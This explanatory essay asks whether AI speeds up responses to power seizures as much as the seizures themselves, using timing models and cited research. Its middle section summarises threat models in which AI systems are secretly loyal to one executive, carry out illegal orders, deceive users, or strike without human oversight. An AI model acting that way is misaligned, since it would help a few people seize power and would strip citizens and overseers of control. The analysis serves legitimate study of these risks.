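# Whether AI speeds up institutional responses as much as power seizures

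## What it means for one side to be faster

A power seizure is an attempt by a leader or small group to take or keep power beyond constitutional limits. The institutional response is the effort by judges, legislators, reporters and opposition movements to detect, stop or reverse it. Judges can rule an order void, legislators can refuse money or remove an official, reporters can expose a plan, and opposition movements can hold mass protests or call a strike.

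Those seizing power and the institutions resisting them are in a race, because a correct court ruling changes little if it comes after a president has replaced the judges and won over the generals. Artificial intelligence (AI) can speed up work on both sides, since a program that drafts a decree can also draft the lawsuit against it. Whether AI helps both sides equally depends first on what "faster" means, and its several meanings here can give opposite answers.

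### Seizures in one stroke and seizures by steps

The familiar kind of power seizure is the coup d'état. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. This definition excludes leaders who already hold office and throw off its limits, and Powell and Thyne removed 52 such "self-coups" while building their dataset. Self-coups are still power seizures. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) calls them executive coups, in which a freely elected leader suspends the constitution outright, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. It lists five in democracies during the 1990s and only one between 2000 and 2013, in Niger.

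A slower form of power seizure has become more common. In what Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one at a time through legal channels such as referendums and friendly majorities. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government changed the penal code in 2004 to let prosecutors charge journalists for discussing subjects the state deemed controversial. A 2010 referendum let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa began in 2007 with a vote for a constitutional assembly, which then sent the elected Congress into permanent recess. By December 2015, a legislature his party dominated had abolished presidential term limits.

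A coup leaves institutions only hours or days to respond, but everyone can see that something has happened. Aggrandizement leaves them years, though each step has a vote or a lawful decree behind it. Bermeo observes that defending democracy is particularly hard when the situation is fluid and ill-defined.

### The stages on each side

A seizure of power goes through planning, recruitment, execution and consolidation. Planners choose the moment, the targets and the legal pretext, and then they must recruit other people. Luttwak's handbook *Coup d'État* (2016, first published in 1968) points out that no overnight coup can happen without prior agreements among the plotters about who does what and who gets what the day after. Reaching those agreements takes time, and informers can overhear the discussions. Recruitment has therefore slowed plots and created chances to discover them, though Forethought's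 *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that AI able to replace soldiers and officials could remove the need for it.

Execution depends heavily on what people believe. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reviews research by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who found that officers tend to join whichever side they expect to win. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, the plotters commanded far more force than Boris Yeltsin. But Yeltsin's camp convinced the army and the public that troops were deserting the plotters, who lost confidence and called off their attack on the parliament. In Turkey in 2016, rebel officers took over a major television station to announce their victory. Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's iPhone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach sees the crowds as a reason to doubt Singh's view that street protest does not matter.

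During consolidation, the new rulers turn temporary control into lasting obedience by filling offices, securing money and silencing rivals. Resistance can still work at this stage. *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017), a monograph from the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, devotes a chapter to preventing the consolidation of a coup already in progress, with France in April 1961 among its cases.

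When power is seized in steps, the four stages overlap and repeat, and one step makes the next easier. A leader who has packed the constitutional court doesn't need to fear its ruling on the next law. The important measure is then tempo, meaning how quickly one side completes its next effective move compared with the other. If a government takes a new step every two months and a constitutional challenge takes six months, three more steps will be in place by the time the court rules on the first.

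A response has three stages. Detection means someone notices the attempt and gathers enough evidence to persuade others. Decision means people with the standing to act commit themselves: a court rules, a party mobilizes its supporters, or a legislature votes with enough members taking part for the vote to be valid (a quorum). Enforcement means those who control the weapons, the keys and the bank accounts act on that decision. For example, a bailiff carries out a court order, or a colonel refuses an order from those seizing power. The stages can overlap, as they did on the streets in Turkey, but a response that lacks any of them fails, as when a court rules against the attempt and the police ignore the judgment.

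### The point of no return

The point of no return is the moment after which a ruling, vote or protest no longer undoes a seizure in practice. With both sides' time counted from the start of the plot, a response can succeed only if

detection time + decision time + enforcement time < time to the point of no return.

Secrecy is valuable to plotters because it leaves defenders less time to respond. If a plot needs sixty days and nobody notices it until day 55, defenders have five days to respond. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), on the oversight of AI laboratories, includes much the same condition, that overseers need the time to act "while intervention can still change the outcome". Judges have long known this problem from ordinary cases. In *Nken v. Holder*, a United States Supreme Court decision about deportation, Roberts (2009) conceded that if a court takes the time it needs, its decision may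 come too late for the person who asked for it.

The point of no return in a power seizure does not come after a fixed number of days. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators hold power for seven days, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. By that rule, the Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. The rule classifies cases for a dataset, but it is little help in identifying when a particular seizure became irreversible from within. Haiti's elected president, overthrown in 1991, returned only in 1994, through a costly international intervention.

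When power is seized in steps, the point after which the seizure can't be stopped is even harder to find, and people may pass it without noticing. Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, describe the puzzle of how small steps can lead to catastrophe when those who stand to lose "do not react in time". Persuasion's *Telltale Signs of Democratic Backsliding* offers one marker, saying that stopping the executive becomes "virtually impossible" once the ruling party dominates elections and the opposition has splintered. That is probably too strong, since its examples include Brazil from 2018, where voters removed the president at the next election. Bermeo also thinks gradual change across a limited set of institutions is less likely to end in outright authoritarian rule than a rapid and broad assault.

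A response must finish in time to succeed, but that may not be enough. In Luo and Przeworski's analysis, citizens sometimes knowingly consent to the erosion of democracy because they find the incumbent so appealing. Faster courts or newspapers do little against a seizure that most voters see and accept.

### Three meanings of "as much"

If AI shortens the work of both sides, it could help them equally in three senses. Both could get the same speed-up, which is the old duration of a process divided by the new one. Both could save the same number of days. Or the response could keep the same chance of acting before the point of no return. The invented figures below show how much the answer can depend on which sense is used.

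| Example | Days to the point of no return | Days the response needs | Speed-up, seizure and response | Days saved, seizure and response | Response in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speed-up | 100, then 25 | 80, then 20 | 4 and 4 | 75 and 60 | Yes, before and after |
| Equal days saved | 100, then 40 | 80, then 20 | 2.5 and 4 | 60 and 60 | Yes, before and after |
| Slow seizure by steps | 1,000, then 250 | 200, then 160 | 4 and 1.25 | 750 and 40 | Yes, before and after |
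| Quick coup | 4, then 3 | 40, then 8 | 1.3 and 5 | 1 and 32 | No, before or after |

Which side finishes first depends on their starting positions as well as on how much each gains from AI, whether the gain is measured as a speed-up or in days saved. In the quick coup, the defenders gain far more than the plotters by both measures but still finish five days too late. They gain far less than the plotters in the slow seizure, yet finish with ninety days to spare.

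An equal speed-up can also hurt the defenders. If AI makes both sides' planned work four times as fast, they still finish in the same order, but in the first example the defenders' margin shrinks from twenty days to five. Suppose that in one case out of five, a missing quorum delays the response by a week, and AI cannot shorten that delay. Before AI, the delayed response took 87 days and still beat the 100-day deadline. With AI, it takes 27 days and misses the 25-day deadline, so the chance of success falls from 100 to 80 percent. If AI instead saved both sides the same number of days, the margin would stay at twenty days and the lost week would do no harm.

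The most important meaning of "faster" is having a better chance of acting in time, because whether institutions act in time decides who governs afterwards. It is also the hardest to observe. Researchers can time a court filing or count the days to a vote, but they can only estimate the chance of stopping a seizure that has not happened.

### Throughput and latency

Measurements of institutional speed can also mislead because throughput can rise without latency falling. Throughput is the number of cases or tasks an institution finishes in a given period, and latency is the time one urgent matter takes from start to effective decision. A bakery that buys a second oven can sell twice as many loaves, but each loaf still takes forty minutes.

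A court can increase its throughput without deciding urgent cases much faster. Suppose court staff spend two days preparing an urgent application, the other side then has seven days to answer, and three judges need three more days to hear argument, confer and write. If software does the staff's part in an hour, the same staff can prepare many more applications in a year. The urgent one still takes about ten days instead of twelve, because the rest consists of human steps, the parts of a process that people must carry out themselves. Higher throughput does shorten the wait for cases stuck in a queue, but urgent cases already wait little in a court that puts emergencies first.

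Against a coup, latency is nearly all that matters. When a government seizes power in steps, throughput matters too, because the government can produce more measures than its opponents can read or challenge. According to Bermeo, Erdoğan's party passed more than five hundred laws in its first two years in office, and someone had to work out which ones weakened a check on power.

Courts have long been able to gain time without judging faster by issuing interim orders, which halt an action while the case is still open. In *Nken*, Roberts explains that judges owe a case considered judgment but cannot always reach it quickly enough to help the person before them. He says interim relief spares them from choosing between "justice on the fly" and a ruling that may come too late to matter. The Supreme Court had itself halted Jean Marc Nken's deportation to Cameroon while it considered what standard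 should govern requests for such orders.

An interim order that officials obey delays the point of no return in a power seizure. Judges don't grant one automatically; they weigh the applicant's likelihood of winning, the risk of irreparable harm, the injury to other parties and the public interest. The Court held that deportation is not irreparable in itself, because a person who wins from abroad can come back. A judge facing a power seizure would have to ask whether a dissolved legislature or a dismissed electoral commission could also be restored, and that harm might be much harder to undo.

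### A gap that is partly deliberate

Some of the defenders' slowness is deliberate. Alexander Hamilton gave the classic argument for this in *The Federalist 70* (1788), an essay urging New Yorkers to adopt the United States Constitution. He wanted one person to hold executive power because "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" are more characteristic of one person than of any group, and diminish as the group grows. But he thought quick decision in a legislature was "oftener an evil than a benefit", because quarrels between parties encourage deliberation and restrain the excesses of a majority, even though they sometimes block good plans.

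Hamilton argued that an energetic executive would protect liberty from "the enterprises and assaults of ambition", much as Rome had turned to a dictator against individuals who aspired to tyranny. This arrangement works badly when the ambitious individual is the executive, who can act quickly while the bodies that must respond deliberate. Hamilton's answer was that a single ruler would be "more narrowly watched and more readily suspected" than a council whose members could hide behind each other. But Hamilton also counted secrecy among the executive's virtues, and secrecy makes a ruler harder to watch.

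A slow legislature can also delay a power seizure when the leader needs new laws to remove a check, as Erdoğan and Correa did. A tool that helps lawmakers pass bills sooner could therefore speed up either side, depending on who holds the majority.

One view is that the need for human deliberation, a quorum and legitimacy (the acceptance of a decision as binding because of who made it and how) slows the defenders, and that AI cannot shorten the time these take. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025 that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds and may not work at AI speeds.

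The second view is that defenders with the same tools will detect, litigate and mobilize fast enough to keep up. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) goes further and proposes AI representatives trained on what citizens value, so that democratic institutions could "act at AI speed while preserving legitimacy".

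## The two arguments about what sets the pace

Whether AI lets defenders keep up depends on which parts of a seizure and a response take the time. People who expect AI to favor seizures start from the parts that humans must do themselves. Their reasoning, the widening-gap argument, has three premises:

1. Every institutional response contains human time, meaning time that AI does not shorten, either because people must carry out a step themselves or because the law makes them wait.
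2. A power seizure contains less human time.
3. Both sides can use AI of similar quality.

If all three hold, AI shortens the seizure by a larger proportion than it shortens the institutional response, and the defenders fall further behind or lose their lead.

People who expect the defenders to hold their own start from the rest of the work. The keeping-up argument has four premises:

1. Most of the time in a response goes on searching, reading, drafting and coordinating, which AI can shorten.
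2. AI is cheap enough for many defenders to use it in parallel.
3. Those seizing power depend on secrecy and on other people's cooperation, which makes them easy to hold up.
4. Defenders need only hold them up until a slower remedy, such as a full court ruling, takes effect.

Almost everyone agrees that AI shortens paperwork. The dispute is over how much else there is to do, and on which side.

### A waking day of 100 minutes

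*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the widening-gap argument in its most general form. It argues that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse first imagine that everything between 1925 and 2025 had happened ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and John F. Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Nikita Khrushchev's ultimatum. If people had also thought and talked ten times as fast, history would have taken the same course in a tenth of the time. But people don't speed up along with technology, so MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second thought experiment, in which technology changes as fast as it really did but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of a normal waking day. They call this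 mismatch between the pace of technology and the pace of human thought asymmetric acceleration.

Institutions respond slowly partly because human brains are slow and partly because some schedules are fixed. In December 2020, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company had announced its final trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one possible reason is a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead, a wait that a better computer would not have shortened.

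People who hurry may also decide badly. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the missile crisis negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks". Judges and legislators who deliberate less to keep up with a fast-moving leader could therefore act in time but make the wrong decision, such as treating a lawful order as the start of a coup.

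This thought experiment, however, compares the speed of people with the speed of technology, whereas a struggle over power is between people. If everyone is awake for 100 minutes a day, the colonels and the president's aides have no more time to act than the judges do, and new surveillance tools and weapons would arrive at a bewildering rate for all of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse do count AI-enabled autocracy among the dangers of a fast decade, but asymmetric acceleration by itself gives no reason to think an autocrat will act before a court can respond. That conclusion needs the premise that seizing power takes fewer waking minutes than responding to the seizure.

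### Older worries about speed

Political theorists were debating the pace of institutions well before people used AI to draft lawsuits. In *The Economic State of Emergency*, William Scheuerman (2000) asked why twentieth-century legislatures so often gave the executive emergency powers over the economy, a practice almost unknown before 1900. Part of his answer is that legislators base statutes on past experience, while a fast-changing economy keeps producing situations they had never seen. When they can't rewrite the law quickly enough, they give the executive broad discretion instead. In 1933, Franklin D. Roosevelt asked for powers as great as he would need against a foreign invader, and Congress delegated a great deal of power to him. American democracy survived, and the Supreme Court struck down some of the new laws. But in Germany and France between the wars, rule by decree became a stage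 on the way to authoritarian government.

Slowness can thus weaken a legislature before a leader tries to seize power, because a leader who already holds powers that legislators gave away has fewer steps left to take. In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed*, Scheuerman similarly argues that constitutions go out of date sooner when society changes quickly, and that the pressure to update them favors quick routes, such as bold reinterpretation by judges, over amendments that need wide public participation. These routes suit a leader who is seizing power by steps, especially one who has already chosen the judges. In *Time and the Separation of Powers*, Scheuerman (2024) compares the separation of powers to finely tuned clockwork that social acceleration disrupts.

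The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, on whom Scheuerman draws, makes the broadest claim, that social, economic and technological change "can no longer effectively be steered by existing democratic institutions" (quoted in Saward 2015, *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*). Rosa argues that change outside politics leaves politicians less time for each decision, while decisions come to need more time because citizens agree on less and the future is harder to predict. In a divided country, opponents of a government that is dismantling checks on its power would face both pressures, since they must first agree on what is happening.

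Saward finds this diagnosis too sweeping. Governments manage to regulate some fast-moving investment markets, and they struggle with slow problems such as aging populations and global warming, so a problem's pace is a poor guide to whether institutions can handle it. The power seizures in Turkey and Ecuador support this. Erdoğan's and Correa's opponents had years to respond, but the leaders had loyal majorities, and faster paperwork would not have changed how those majorities voted.

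### Do seizures contain less human time?

Hamilton's belief that one person acts faster than an assembly goes back at least to John Locke, who compared emergency power to pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. More recently, the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule have argued that presidents can "act with much greater unity, force, and dispatch" than Congress because the executive is a hierarchy. If they are right, they supply the premise missing from the widening-gap argument, at least when the person seizing power already runs the government.

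Scheuerman doubts it, pointing out in *President Trump's 'Get it Done Faster' Emergency* (Verfassungsblog, 2019) that a modern executive is a huge organization with many heads and is often sluggish. His example is Donald Trump's declaration of a national emergency in February 2019 to build a wall on the Mexican border. Trump explained, "I just want to get it done faster, that's all." But after a government shutdown, Congress had quickly negotiated a budget compromise, which Trump signed, and had turned down his request for the wall.

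The declaration gave Trump a way to go ahead without Congress's agreement. Skipping other people's consent is probably the main reason to expect a seizure to take less human time, since five people who answer to one leader have less to negotiate than five hundred legislators who answer to different voters. This saves time only as long as officials carry out the orders. If a treasury official refuses to release the money, the leader has to persuade or replace that person, which adds human time later.

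A coup from outside the government takes more human time at the start, because its plotters must first reach the secret agreements that Luttwak describes. Whether a seizure takes less human time than the response to it therefore depends on who is attempting it and how many people they need. Forethought's warning that AI could replace soldiers and officials is very important to the widening-gap argument because replacing them could remove human time from nearly any seizure.

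### Hours of work and days on the calendar

According to the keeping-up argument, AI could make most of an institution's response almost instant, because so much of the response is office work. Lawyers who challenge a decree look for precedents, read the government's filings and draft an application. Parliamentary staff compare a long bill with existing law line by line. AI can do much of this work in minutes.

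But only elapsed time matters in a race, and it can differ greatly from hours of work. In the urgent court application described earlier, preparation took two of the twelve days. Suppose twenty lawyers worked ten hours on each of those days, or 400 hours in total, and the three judges later spent a combined 60 hours on the case. Preparation then accounts for 87 percent of the labor but only 17 percent of the elapsed time. Even if AI made preparation instant, the response would finish only two days sooner, though someone who looked only at timesheets would expect AI to transform it.

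Coordination partly supports each argument. Software can find an hour when forty opposition legislators are free and send each of them a briefing on the points they care about, but it can't make them agree on a joint candidate for speaker. They still need time to reach that agreement themselves.

Working in parallel helps most with tasks that people can divide. Fifty civic groups could have split the five hundred laws of Erdoğan's first two years, taking ten each. With AI, each group could scan all five hundred overnight, and if one missed a dangerous clause, the other forty-nine could catch it. Detection should improve a great deal. But the groups' findings all go to the same constitutional court and compete for the same public's attention, so ten times as many warnings may lengthen the queue there.

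Cheap AI also doesn't guarantee that both sides will adopt it equally soon. Enow's *The 30-Day problem* describes a Pentagon directive of January 2026 that calls for deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Judges and legislators face no such deadline and must buy software through ordinary procurement, so they could end up a model or two behind the executive they are supposed to check. Volunteers and small newsrooms can avoid the procurement delay by subscribing.

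Having many defenders also helps because a single success may be enough. Suppose a court, a legislature and a general strike each have an independent 40 percent chance of stopping a seizure in time. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. If AI raises each chance to 50 percent, the combined chance rises to 87.5 percent. A seizure often requires several successes at once, since its leaders may need the army, the treasury and the broadcasters, and the slowest of these sets their pace. The calculation overstates the defenders' chances, though, because real chances are seldom independent, and police who ignore a judge, for example, will probably ignore the legislature too.

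The premise about delay is strongest for a coup, because each extra day gives informers and wavering officers another chance to act. Leaders who seize power gradually depend much less on secrecy. They still need cooperation, but a delay of a few weeks does little harm to a popular president with a secure majority.

### Amdahl's law

A rule from computing shows how much depends on human time. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, so the rest of the program limits the gain. The usual formula for Amdahl's law is

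speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

For a seizure or a response, p is the share of the pre-AI duration that AI can shorten, and s is how many times faster AI makes that part. The remaining share, 1 − p, is human time.

In a hypothetical race, a response and a seizure would each take 30 days without AI, and AI does its share of the work, p, 20 times as fast. The response includes 10 days of human work, so its p is two-thirds. The other 20 days shrink to one, and the response takes 11 days. If the seizure includes only 3 days of human work, its p is 0.9 and the other 27 days shrink to 1.35. The seizure then takes 4.35 days and finishes more than six days before the response. If the seizure instead includes 15 days of human work, it takes 15.75 days, and the response finishes almost five days before it.

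| Invented case, 30 days each without AI | Human days | Days AI can shorten | Total with AI | Speed-up | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 10 | 20, then 1 | 11 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Seizure with little human time | 3 | 27, then 1.35 | 4.35 | 6.9 | 10 |
| Seizure with much human time | 15 | 15, then 0.75 | 15.75 | 1.9 | 2 |

The last column shows the speed-up if AI did its share instantly. The formula then becomes 1/(1 − p), and the response still takes 10 days. Better software therefore soon stops helping the defenders much. Doubling s from 20 to 40 saves them half a day, while removing five of the human days saves all five.

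The race also changes when one side starts with a large lead. If s is the same for both sides, the number of days by which the response finishes after the seizure is

(1 − 1/s) × (extra human days in the response) + (1/s) × (extra total days in the response without AI).

As s grows, the weight on human time approaches one and the weight on the old totals approaches zero. Suppose the seizure with 3 human days used to take 300 days in total. Without AI, a response that takes 30 days wins by 270. At an s of 20, the seizure takes 17.85 days and the response takes 11, so the defenders still win, but by less than a week. At an s of 100, the seizure takes just under 6 days and the response takes 10.2, so the defenders lose even though their tools improved as much as their opponents' did. The seizure becomes faster than the response when s reaches about 40.

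By the same arithmetic, defenders who used to be too slow can become fast enough. A seizure that took 20 days, 15 of them human, used to finish ten days before the 30-day response. At an s of 20, the seizure takes 15.25 days and finishes more than four days after the response.

These totals assume that the response begins on the same day as the seizure, which favors the defenders. An 11-day response can stop the seizure that takes 15.75 days only if someone notices the plot within the first 4.75 days. It is too slow to stop the seizure that takes 4.35 days, even if it begins immediately, unless the defenders delay the seizure by at least 6.65 days and impose that delay before day 4.35. The keeping-up argument therefore requires a blocking measure that takes effect quickly as well as one that lasts, because a measure that takes a week to impose would come too late.

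Amdahl's law treats the work as a single chain of tasks, but when tasks run in parallel, the human time on one branch may not matter. If party leaders bargain for six days while a court waits ten days for a hearing, and the ruling alone would be enough, the bargaining adds no delay. The speed of a response depends on the human time on the quickest effective route, whereas the speed of a seizure that needs several things at once depends on the human time on the slowest of them.

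Using AI can create work for people as well as remove it. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the answer after about a third of requests, and more often when the request required more expertise. If lawyers spent two days checking what AI had drafted, the 11-day response would take 13 days. Plotters might skip the checks, but they would risk sending a forged order with the wrong general's name on it.

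Science also gives some evidence that when AI speeds up one stage of work, the bottleneck moves to a later stage. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and the survey also found substantial demand for checking results. These are self-reports, and a laboratory has no opponent trying to finish first. Still, judges and editors could face a similar backlog if AI multiplies complaints and leads faster than they can examine them. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery depends on tasks AI "may not yet be very good at". But p can rise as AI improves, and some work may take human time today only because software cannot do it yet.

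### Four kinds of human time

Human time, treated so far as one number, comes from at least four sources, and people can change some of them far more easily than others. Suppose the ten human days in the invented response consist of two days of attention, three of bargaining, four of legally required delay and one of acts that only an officeholder can perform.

Attention is the time people need to read, understand and make up their minds. A judge can read a ten-minute summary instead of a 300-page file, but is then trusting the summary. Anyone who has to answer for a decision needs to give it some attention. The wait before a matter gets attention is more a result of habit, and a chief judge can shorten it by clearing the week's other hearings. Saward adds that politicians can create moments, for example by staging a speech or an event that marks a turning point. Opponents of a step-by-step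 seizure could do this by presenting one law as the test, so that the public focuses on it instead of dividing its attention among dozens of technical changes. A small group seizing power needs fewer people to make up their minds, and it can use up its opponents' attention by issuing many measures at once.

Bargaining is the time people spend agreeing on terms. AI can draft offers and estimate what each party might accept, but negotiators often hold out to learn how badly the other side needs a deal, and they will keep doing so as long as their interests differ. Bargaining is therefore essential wherever several parties must consent, but its length is not fixed. Opposition parties that agreed in calmer times on who would lead a joint protest have less left to settle in a crisis. Plotters also bargain over posts and rewards, but secrecy makes it harder for them to do so in advance.

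Legally required delay is the easiest kind to identify because it is written down. It includes notice periods, fixed gaps between readings of a bill, and deadlines for a reply. None of these is essential in the way that understanding a case is, and those with the authority to set a period can shorten it, though they may have good reasons not to. A notice period, for example, gives the other side time to prepare. In March 2000, Swiss voters rejected an initiative to speed up lawmaking by shortening their democratic procedures.

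Legal delays also restrain a leader who takes power through legal channels, while officers staging a coup ignore them. Shortening these delays for everyone would therefore help defenders against a coup but might hurt them against such a leader. Shortening only the notice needed to challenge an emergency decree would avoid most of that risk.

Only an officeholder can issue a court ruling, vote in a legislature or give a military order. The act itself may take seconds, but others must wait for the officeholder to arrive or for enough members to make a quorum. The officeholder's act remains essential as long as people would not accept software in that role as legitimate. Meeting in one building during office hours is a habit, which a duty judge or a secure remote vote can replace. Those seizing power also need officeholders to move troops and release money. They can dismiss the ones who refuse,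 but each dismissal takes time, and the others learn from it that something is wrong.

Reform could cut the ten days of human time to 4.25. The two days of attention would remain, but earlier agreements would cut bargaining from three days to one, a new rule would cut the notice period from four days to one, and officeholders on call would act within six hours instead of a day. With one more day for the work that AI does, the response would take 5.25 days instead of 11. The seizure with 3 human days would still finish first, at 4.35 days. But the defenders would now need to delay it by less than a day, which a judge's overnight order or a single hesitant commander might achieve.

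## How AI shortens a power seizure, and where it does not

A power seizure can manage with three human days only if its leaders need very little from other people. AI would shorten a seizure most by doing the jobs of people who can now refuse, bargain or call a reporter, because the leaders would no longer have to persuade them.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this point central to Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups. They observe that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through a society. If AI could do all that work while obeying one person, an arrangement they call singular loyalty, this dependence would end.

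They don't expect AI to be loyal to leaders by default, since the public will press for systems that follow the law. But a leader could acquire loyal systems without proposing a coup, or even planning one at the time. In one of their scenarios, military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival country rises. The head of state insists that the robots obey their commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both him and the law without settling which takes priority, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders.

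A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. Suppose each person who knows about it has an independent 2 percent chance of giving it away. A plot with fifty members then has a 0.98⁵⁰ chance of staying secret, or about 36 percent. With five members, the chance is about 90 percent. Defenders would therefore notice the seizure later, while it would reach its point of no return sooner. Court orders against the coup would also be harder to enforce, because software designed to obey the leader would not carry them out.

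The second danger Forethought describes is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. An executive at a leading AI company could most easily arrange this. If AI systems already did most of the company's research, the executive could order them to build the loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would then pass it on to the next, and an army would eventually buy some of these systems. Recruitment for the coup would therefore happen inside the company's computers, perhaps years in advance, and the coup itself could begin with a single order.

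Even if the AI were secretly loyal, the company would still have to train each generation, and the army would still have to test, buy and deploy the systems, which would take years. Defenders could use that time to inspect the systems, though they would have to search hard while nothing seemed wrong. When Forethought published its report in April 2025, developers could already train AI to deceive its users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover.

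The report also warns that a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and Forethought expects that delay to matter more once AI speeds up AI research. Within a company, rules that keep dangerous abilities away from ordinary employees may not bind the chief executive.

The assumption that both sides use AI of similar quality would fail if the plotters had exclusive access to a better model. In the invented 30-day race above, a response that needs 10 human days beats a seizure that needs 15 when both sides have equally good tools. If the plotters' tools make office work a hundred times as fast and the defenders' make it only twice as fast, the seizure takes 15.15 days and the response takes 20. The defenders would win again if their tools made it five times as fast, because they would finish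 in 14 days. A better model gives the plotters only a limited advantage because they have so little office work left to shorten.

Exclusive access to AI would matter much more if it helped plotters do without other people. Forethought describes a small group that uses superior hacking skills to take over an army's autonomous weapons, or has AI design new weapons in place of engineers who might expose the plot. The group might not need a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

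Existing military software gives some idea of how far AI can reduce the number of people needed for a power seizure. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) says that 20 people using Maven, a Pentagon AI system, can replicate work that used to require 2,000. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 Iranian targets in 24 hours in the war that the United States and Israel began on February 28. One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and the Pentagon had still not published its findings on November 26. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the software, says there is no evidence that it was at fault. Officers who will strike a foreign enemy may still refuse to move against their own parliament, but a staff of 20 has far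 fewer people who might refuse than a staff of 2,000.

Forethought's scenarios assume AI much more capable than Maven, able to outperform the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning and weapons development. Forethought wrote that the systems of April 2025 were far from that. Singular and secret loyalties also become dangerous only after governments and armies have put AI in important positions. Until then, plotters can use AI to write better plans, but they still need people to carry them out.

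### Executive action that outruns review

A president who already runs the government may not need robot soldiers. Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work in the US Justice Department's National Security Division, argues that existing AI, or AI only a few years away, could concentrate power in the White House in five ways:

- AI-enabled attacks would create a lasting state of emergency, and courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies.
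- Automated surveillance would let the government enforce every law against every violator, instead of choosing which cases deserve its limited staff.
- Personalized government messages would drown out critics.
- Secrecy rules would hide military AI whose decisions even its designers can't explain.
- AI trained on the president's preferences would check the work of officials throughout the executive branch.

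Speed matters most to his arguments about emergencies, military secrecy and control of officials. In his emergency scenario, a foreign adversary uses AI to attack the power grid. Within hours the president invokes emergency laws, and software starts to monitor network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis passes in 48 hours, but the monitoring continues. Presidents could sign emergency orders quickly long before AI, as Franklin D. Roosevelt did when he closed every bank in March 1933. AI makes it faster to carry out such orders, because the government can start checking millions of transactions without first hiring and training inspectors.

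His military scenario is even faster. At 3:47 a.m. a foreign AI system probes the American power grid. An American system detects the probe within 30 milliseconds, chooses to counterattack in less than a second and disables foreign military networks within three minutes. An officer hears about it at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and congressional leaders later that day, after CNN breaks the story.

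This is a good example of lost oversight but a weak example of a power seizure, since the president has no more say in the attack than Congress does. The system would help a leader take power only if that leader had shaped its standing instructions in advance. It also acts on computer networks, which software can reach directly, while disabling a legislature takes longer because its members can meet in another building.

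Control of officials affects the pace of a seizure more directly. The federal government has nearly three million employees, and many of them can delay an order, misread it or never learn what the president wants. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would say "Do this! Do that!" as president and nothing would happen. For much the same reason, Scheuerman doubted that executives act quickly.

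Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove this obstacle. In early 2025 the administration emailed federal employees an offer of deferred resignation, and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit set up to cut spending, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort the replies. He imagines a later system, trained on a president's speeches and orders, that checks whether every memo agrees with the president's wishes. Officials could still resist such a system, but no longer quietly or by pretending to have misunderstood.

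In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) generalize these arguments into the hypothesis that advances in AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts unless governments adopt measures to prevent it. A single hierarchy can direct AI more easily than a divided legislature can, and the executive has more tasks to give it. They also point out that AI officials would not leak. Whistleblowers exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib, and an executive could avoid such exposure by assigning its most controversial work to software.

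Their most important claim about speed is that fast, coordinated action could leave courts no chance to issue an injunction, an order that requires or forbids something. If an agency needs three weeks to send 1,400 letters, a judge has time to stop it after the first hundred. But if software sends them all overnight, the last letter arrives before the first recipient has found a lawyer. People can then only seek a remedy for harm already done, which is harder to win against the federal government and may be inadequate.

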